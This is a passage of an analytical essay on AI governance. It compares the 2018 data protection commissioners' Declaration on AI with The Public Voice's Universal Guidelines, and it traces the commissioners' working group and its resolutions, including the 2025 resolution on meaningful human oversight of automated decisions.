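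The difference is easy to exaggerate. In the memorandum, the coalition called protecting the individual "a fundamental goal", but it also wanted fairness assessments to include existing problems that an AI system might amplify. An assessor who followed that advice could have found the pattern in the exam results.

Only the Declaration includes privacy by design and by default, as part of principle 4. Privacy by design means considering privacy while planning a system, and privacy by default means users get the protective settings without having to look for them. The pharmacy would have had to consider both before it built the chatbot.

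Several of the Declaration's other additions depend heavily on goodwill. Clause 2b encourages common standards and the sharing of good practice, and clause 2c favours education, research and training. Clause 2d calls for "demonstrable governance processes", such as trusted third parties and independent ethics committees. A firm could set up a committee, ignore its advice and still cite the committee as its governance process. The clause would be stronger if firms had to publish the advice or explain why they had rejected it.

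The Declaration gives market concentration even less attention. Its preamble mentions the risks of a "current trend of market concentration" in AI, and its closing paragraphs propose cooperation with competition and consumer regulators, but none of its six principles addresses the subject. The commissioners had no powers over mergers or monopolies, which may explain why they left it to others.

### A privacy coalition without a privacy principle

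*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020), a study from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, compared 36 prominent documents on AI principles. It sorted 47 principles into eight themes, including privacy, accountability, safety and security, and human control of technology. The study covered the Guidelines but not the Declaration, whereas Jobin and colleagues had both among their 84 documents. Because the Guidelines lack data protection rules, they were the only one of the 36 documents without a privacy principle, even though a privacy organisation had set up the coalition that wrote them.

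The result is defensible. The terms "privacy" and "personal data" do not appear in the Guidelines, which also contain none of the privacy theme's principles, such as consent, control over the use of data, erasure, correction and privacy by design.

The ban on secret profiling comes closest, and anyone who works on privacy would probably recognise it as a privacy rule. But it prohibits secrecy, so an institution could openly keep a detailed profile of every citizen without breaching Guideline 10. The memorandum also justifies the ban by the need for "independent accountability". A researcher could therefore reasonably place it under accountability or transparency.

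The Guidelines' roots in data protection law do not change this. The coalition traced its transparency principle to data protection laws, but it kept their rules on explaining decisions and ensuring good data and left out their limits on collection and reuse. Researchers who classify a principle by its content will file a right to an explanation under transparency, whatever law it came from. The purpose rule in the October draft would probably have counted as control over the use of data, so deleting it may have made the Guidelines the exception.

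The study suggests that the Guidelines leave a practical gap, but it does not show that the coalition was indifferent to privacy. A government that copied only the Guidelines into law would still need a data protection statute to deal with the pharmacy. The Declaration would have counted under the privacy theme several times over.

### How a country index treats the two texts

CAIDP rates countries every year on how well their AI policies match democratic values. The 2026 edition covers 90 countries and uses twelve metrics, which Rotenberg (2026) listed in *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance*, a talk in Toronto in May. The metrics include whether a country has endorsed and implemented the OECD's AI principles and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and whether it has endorsed the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

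No metric on the list mentions the Guidelines. The list repeats public participation, so it has only eleven different metrics, and a missing one could conceivably concern the Guidelines. That seems unlikely, because individuals and organisations signed them and there is no list of governments to count.

The Guidelines still matter to the people who make the index. CAIDP's *About the Center for AI and Digital Policy* lists promoting them as one of the organisation's goals. Yoder, who edited the 2025 edition, and Randolph placed them among the frameworks that "figure prominently" in the index's evaluations. Researchers appear to use the Guidelines as background when judging a country, without awarding separate points for them.

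The Declaration may count indirectly. The last metric on Rotenberg's list is "Endorsed AI Privacy Guidance", which he did not define there. It is probably a new name for an older metric on the Global Privacy Assembly's AI resolutions. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values 2022* (2023) added the Assembly's 2022 resolution on facial recognition to that metric, and the next edition added one on generative AI. It is unclear from those accounts whether a country also gets credit for the 2018 Declaration.

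The first edition reprinted the Guidelines and a 2020 resolution on AI and accountability, but not the Declaration. The Global Privacy Assembly (2020) recalled the Declaration and its principle of accountability in the opening of that resolution, so a country that supported the resolution endorsed at least that reference. This is weak evidence that the index measures support for the Declaration.

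The index is also a poor guide to either text's effect on governments. In the preface to the 2020 edition, Rotenberg wrote that endorsement was easy to measure and "implementation, not so much". The same edition found that, of the hundreds of ethical frameworks for AI, only the OECD and G20 principles had "significantly shaped" national policies and practices. Rotenberg had been central to the Guidelines and edited that report, so he had every reason to credit the Guidelines with more influence if he had found evidence of it.

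## The commissioners' working group from 2019 to 2026

The Declaration created a permanent working group of privacy authorities to promote its six principles to governments, standards bodies, designers, researchers, companies and the people who use AI systems. Like the conference, the group had no legal powers of its own and could only draft texts and try to persuade.

The group held its first call in January 2019, according to the ICDPPC's *Working Group on Ethics and Data protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). France's CNIL, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner and the EDPS became its co-chairs, and the EDPS also ran the secretariat. Nineteen delegations and observers had taken part or expressed interest by the time of that report. Korea's authority later became a fourth co-chair. By July 2025 the group had about forty member authorities and seven observers, including the OECD and the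 International Committee of the Red Cross, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025).

The group's first plan, for 2019 to 2021, had ten items. The group would collect AI guidelines and real cases, from school admissions to political advertising, and survey the authorities' expertise. It would also draft several statements and resolutions, including one on human responsibility for AI systems. The Italian authority took on the possible conflict between removing bias from AI systems and limiting data collection. Companies may argue that they need as much personal data as possible to remove bias, while data protection law requires them to collect no more than necessary.

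The last two items covered AI's harm to the environment and to people, and its effects on inequality. Neither had a lead authority. Clause 1b of the Declaration had called for attention to AI's effects on society at large only a few months earlier, but some members doubted that they, as data protection specialists, could speak on these subjects. The group considered keeping to narrow points within its expertise or working with other regulators.

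### The consultation on the Declaration

The public could comment on the Declaration until 15 February 2019, and seventeen submissions arrived. Eight came from companies and trade associations, including Google, the insurers Aviva and AIG, and the European Banking Federation. One represented eight Latin American non-governmental organisations. The others came from a think tank, a Bavarian data protection commissioner, the Danish Business Authority and five respondents in a mixed category that included individuals. The Hong Kong authority, which summarised the submissions, advised readers to bear in mind the large share from business and noted that nobody from the Asia-Pacific region had replied. The summary does not name EPIC as a respondent.

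All the respondents supported the six principles in general, which is unsurprising given how broad they are. But the respondents disagreed about what the principles should require.

The European Banking Federation objected to clause 5c, on solely automated decisions. It wanted the commissioners to permit automated decisions and give people a right to request human review of significant ones. Under its proposal, the bank in the loan example could refuse the woman automatically, and an employee would review her case only if she asked. The federation pointed out that Europeans were still arguing over whether Article 22 of the GDPR was a prohibition or only a right to ask for a non-automated decision. The CJEU rejected the banks' preferred reading in 2023, ruling that Article 22 was a prohibition.

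A Danish respondent who signed as "Observer" had the opposite worry, that nobody challenges an automated system's decisions once an institution has adopted it. The respondent proposed that staff handle any challenged decision without algorithms. This would have closed the gap in clause 5c that lets a bank answer a challenge by rerunning its software.

Industry also had doubts about algorithmic transparency. Google argued that publishing source code would not necessarily explain a result and could help people misuse the system. Aviva wanted to keep commercially sensitive information confidential. The think tank CIPL considered it practically impossible to explain how certain complex algorithms reach a result, and suggested human review and complaint channels instead.

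Google was right about source code, but its point does little for a refused borrower. She wants to know that an unpaid debt counted against her, and the bank can tell her that without showing her any code. CIPL's argument is harder to dismiss, but its remedy is a review by an employee, who cannot check how the software reached its decision if nobody can work that out. The employee would have to decide the application afresh, which is probably more work than most lenders have in mind when they offer a review.

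The Latin American organisations wanted institutions to have a stronger duty to respect people's rights, with or without consent, because they thought it unfair to expect individuals to inform themselves about such complex systems and no longer trusted informed consent to protect people as intended. They also called for independent audits of AI in public bodies, and for data protection authorities with legal powers, steady budgets and trained staff.

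The two sides also disagreed about harm to groups. Bitkom, a German industry association, thought such effects too ambiguous for data protection authorities to assess. The Latin American organisations gave the example of AI that uses biased databases to identify the parts of a city where crime is most likely. Police would then focus on everyone who lives there, including people who aren't in the databases.

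The Latin American organisations had the better case on these questions. Firmer wording would have mattered most in the countries where the Declaration protects people least, because customers of European banks could already rely on the GDPR.

Because the Declaration was already final, the comments could influence only the group's later work. The summary ended with advice that members take note of it. No item in the plan is clearly a response to a particular submission.

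### The roundtable in Tunis

On 12 June 2019, staff from the CNIL, the EDPS and the Canadian authority met privately with eight organisations at RightsCon, Access Now's digital rights conference in Tunis. The eight included Access Now, Amnesty International, AlgorithmWatch, Wikimedia and the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights.

Several participants wanted the data protection authorities to concentrate on enforcing existing law. One thought that further governance principles might not be needed. Another questioned whether the authorities should deal with discrimination, since much of the law on it lies outside their remit. The participants suggested more practical tasks for the commissioners, such as gathering their decisions on AI in one place and explaining the limits of anonymisation, which companies often present as a solution to the privacy problems of AI.

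This was good advice for authorities that had a law to enforce. Unlike campaigners, they could order a bank to change its practices, a power they would not use by writing another list of principles. The advice was less useful for countries without such a law, as the participants seem to have recognised when they called comprehensive data protection laws a prerequisite for developing AI.

### The Guidelines and the Berlin Group

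The 2019 ICDPPC report does not mention the Guidelines, although it includes the group's plan, the consultation summary and notes on the roundtable. The group may still have known about them. The group's collection of AI principles gave priority to documents from members and observers but was open to documents from others, especially international organisations.

EPIC did connect the Guidelines with a different group of regulators, the International Working Group on Data Protection, usually called the Berlin Group. EPIC wrote that the group's 2019 paper on AI shared principles with the Guidelines. The group has a similar name to the commissioners' working group but is a separate body, and the EDPS's *International conferences* lists its meetings apart from those of the Global Privacy Assembly. EPIC was the Guidelines' main promoter, so its remark is at most evidence that the two documents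 are similar.

### The resolutions on AI from 2020 to 2025

The fifth item in the group's plan was a statement on the accountability of human actors for AI systems, which the conference might adopt in 2020. Canada and Hong Kong were to lead the work. The Assembly adopted a resolution on accountability in AI in 2020, which very likely grew out of the plan, since the subject and date match.

The 2020 resolution partly filled a gap in the Declaration. The commissioners urged organisations to consider naming a contact person who could take people's concerns about automated decisions and trigger an evaluation and human intervention. The refused borrower would then at least know whom to contact. Guideline 3 is firmer about naming the institution but does not require a contact person.

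In 2023 the Assembly adopted resolutions on generative AI and on AI in employment. The main sponsors of the employment resolution were the member authorities of the United Kingdom, Italy and Germany. The commissioners stressed that workers should be able to obtain a meaningful human review of decisions about them, and that the review should be recorded. The working group then took up the resolution's implementation, under the same three authorities.

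It is less clear who drafted the resolution on generative AI. The resolution gave the working group the task of preparing an interim report on members' work in this area, but that does not show that the group wrote the resolution. The CNIL led the task with Korean support.

The Future of Privacy Forum reported that two of the three resolutions of 2025 concerned AI. One dealt with the collection, use and disclosure of personal data to train and fine-tune AI models, including in situations like that of the pharmacy and its customers' messages. The other dealt with human oversight. The first seems to have come from member authorities, since the working group's report of July 2025 lists only the human oversight resolution as a draft for that year's assembly.

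### When a human check is more than a formality

The Canadian authority submitted the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025) on behalf of the working group. Thirteen authorities co-sponsored it, including all four that chaired the group.

The project had started with a narrower aim. In 2024 the group wanted a clear, agreed definition of meaningful human review of automated decisions, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Ethics and Data Protection in AI Working Group Annual Report* (2024). In the final text, the commissioners distinguished human oversight, which runs through the whole decision process, from human review, a later check in which the affected person can present their case. Instead of a definition, they gave considerations, "some or all" of which may affect whether oversight is meaningful.

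The resolution quotes clause 3e of the Declaration, on giving people enough information to enable overall human control, but not clause 5c, which is closer to its subject. It does address a weakness that clause 5c shares with Guideline 2, the case of an employee who clicks "confirm" on every refusal. The commissioners treated a decision as fully automated if human oversight of it was not sufficient and meaningful.

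Suppose the bank now assigns an employee to check the software's refusals. The commissioners' six considerations would apply to her work as follows:

- **Agency:** she can overrule the software without fearing for her job.
- **Clarity of role:** she knows whether she is assessing a decision, accepting or changing a recommendation, or treating the score as one piece of information among several.
- **Knowledge and expertise:** she understands lending, the software's limits and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.
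- **Resources:** she has enough time, a reasonable workload and the relevant data, and where appropriate she can put questions to the applicant.
- **Timing and effectiveness:** she sees the case early enough to prevent or reduce the harm.
- **Evaluation and accountability:** the bank judges her on how carefully she works, not on the decisions she reaches, and remains accountable for the result.

This is a much better test than simply requiring a human decision. An employee with two minutes per file and a target for confirmed refusals would fail it, even though she would meet Guideline 2's requirement that a person make the final determination.

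The commissioners also suggested ways for an organisation to test its own oversight. One is "secret shopping", in which a bank, for example, deliberately adds wrong decisions to those an employee reviews to see whether she catches them. If she approved a refusal based on another person's debt, the bank would learn, before a real customer was harmed, that its safeguard did not work.

The commissioners' suggestion that overseers document their decisions, particularly when they reject the software's, could backfire. The records would help the bank find patterns of error, but disagreeing with the software would take more work than agreeing, giving a tired employee another reason to click "confirm". The bank could reduce this problem by requiring equally full reasons for a sample of her approvals.

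### After the harm

The resolution and the Guidelines' explanatory memorandum both accept that a person cannot check every automated decision, but the commissioners were more sceptical than The Public Voice of checks that come only after a failure. The commissioners considered oversight unlikely to be meaningful if people can seek recourse only after a decision has affected them.

This allows some later review. If the bank reconsiders the refusal within a day, the woman can still buy the flat she needs the loan for, but after three months the seller will have found another buyer. On the commissioners' view, the review must come before the consequences. The memorandum has no such condition, so the resolution is stricter in this respect.

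But the commissioners made their own concession for systems that make decisions too fast or in too great a number for anyone to monitor each one. They said organisations should then consider alternatives such as analysing samples. Sampling can show that a lender's software confuses customers with similar names in one case in a thousand, but it doesn't help a customer whose case was not in the sample unless the lender then looks for the other cases. Like the memorandum, the resolution gives no test of what is practicable, so a high-volume lender could easily use this exception too.

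The commissioners warned that human oversight cannot make up for an AI system that is fundamentally flawed or used for the wrong purpose. An organisation has to decide first whether it should use AI for the task at all.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a member of the working group, abstained on the resolution. The text gives no reason, so it is unclear whether the FTC objected to the content or to endorsing international texts of this kind. The Assembly still adopted the resolution, but the abstention weakened its claim to express a common position, since many of the largest AI companies are American. Linkomies, in *Global privacy commissioners adopt resolutions on AI*, judged that the Assembly's resolutions carry much weight, although its wide membership makes consensus difficult on more controversial subjects.

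### Unfinished work and the return to Brussels

The group met twice in 2025, on 4 February and 4 June, before it reported in July. Three of the five items in its work plan had a lead authority. The other two, on auditing AI systems and discrimination in insurance, had none, and the group moved them to its next plan. The British, German and Kenyan authorities were willing to take part in the auditing work, but nobody had offered to lead it.

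The delay on auditing is more serious. The group wanted to find out which authorities could audit an AI system, what audits they had done and what tools they had built. Clause 2a of the Declaration relies on audits for accountability, and an authority that cannot do one has to largely trust a company's account of its software. The group had planned a survey of its members' expertise in 2019, and six years later it was still trying to gather this basic information.

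Through the insurance project, the group wanted to learn its members' positions on using sensitive data, such as race and health, to set insurance prices, and perhaps to draft a resolution. The project would have returned to a dispute from the consultation, when CIPL argued that developers need such data to detect and avoid discrimination.

Other plans were more modest. Hong Kong proposed a checklist for organisations writing rules on their employees' use of generative AI, and the group planned to keep a list of the authorities' AI guidelines, updated twice a year. Overall, the group has done better at drafting resolutions than at research. A resolution needs one determined authority and some willing co-sponsors, and Canada took a leading part in the work on both accountability and human oversight. Comparing auditing skills is harder because many authorities must contribute staff time, and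 some would have to admit that they have little to report.

The group does not appear to have published a 2026 report by early December, so it is unclear whether either postponed project has found a lead. The Assembly had planned to meet in Dubai in December 2026, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *47th GPA Accreditation Resolution* (2026). The Global Privacy Assembly's *GPA Newsletter June* (2026) then announced a meeting in Brussels in the week of 16 November, alongside an IAPP congress, and Guernsey Press' *ODPA at Global Privacy Assembly* (2026) confirms that the meeting took place there.

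According to the CNIL's *AI and Education*, the Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in education with eleven principles, including strict purpose limitation and the best interests of the child. The CNIL presented the resolution as part of the work of the Digital Education Working Group, which it also chairs. The AI group had noticed a year earlier that its subject was spreading to the Assembly's other groups, when it contacted them to look for overlaps between their plans.

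The commissioners also adopted a resolution on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The CNIL did not name the resolution's sponsor. The 2025 approach to oversight is hard to apply to such systems. For example, an agent that handles a bank's correspondence might take hundreds of small actions in an hour. An employee who checks a sample of them the next morning would be too late to stop the agent from sending a customer's file to the wrong person.
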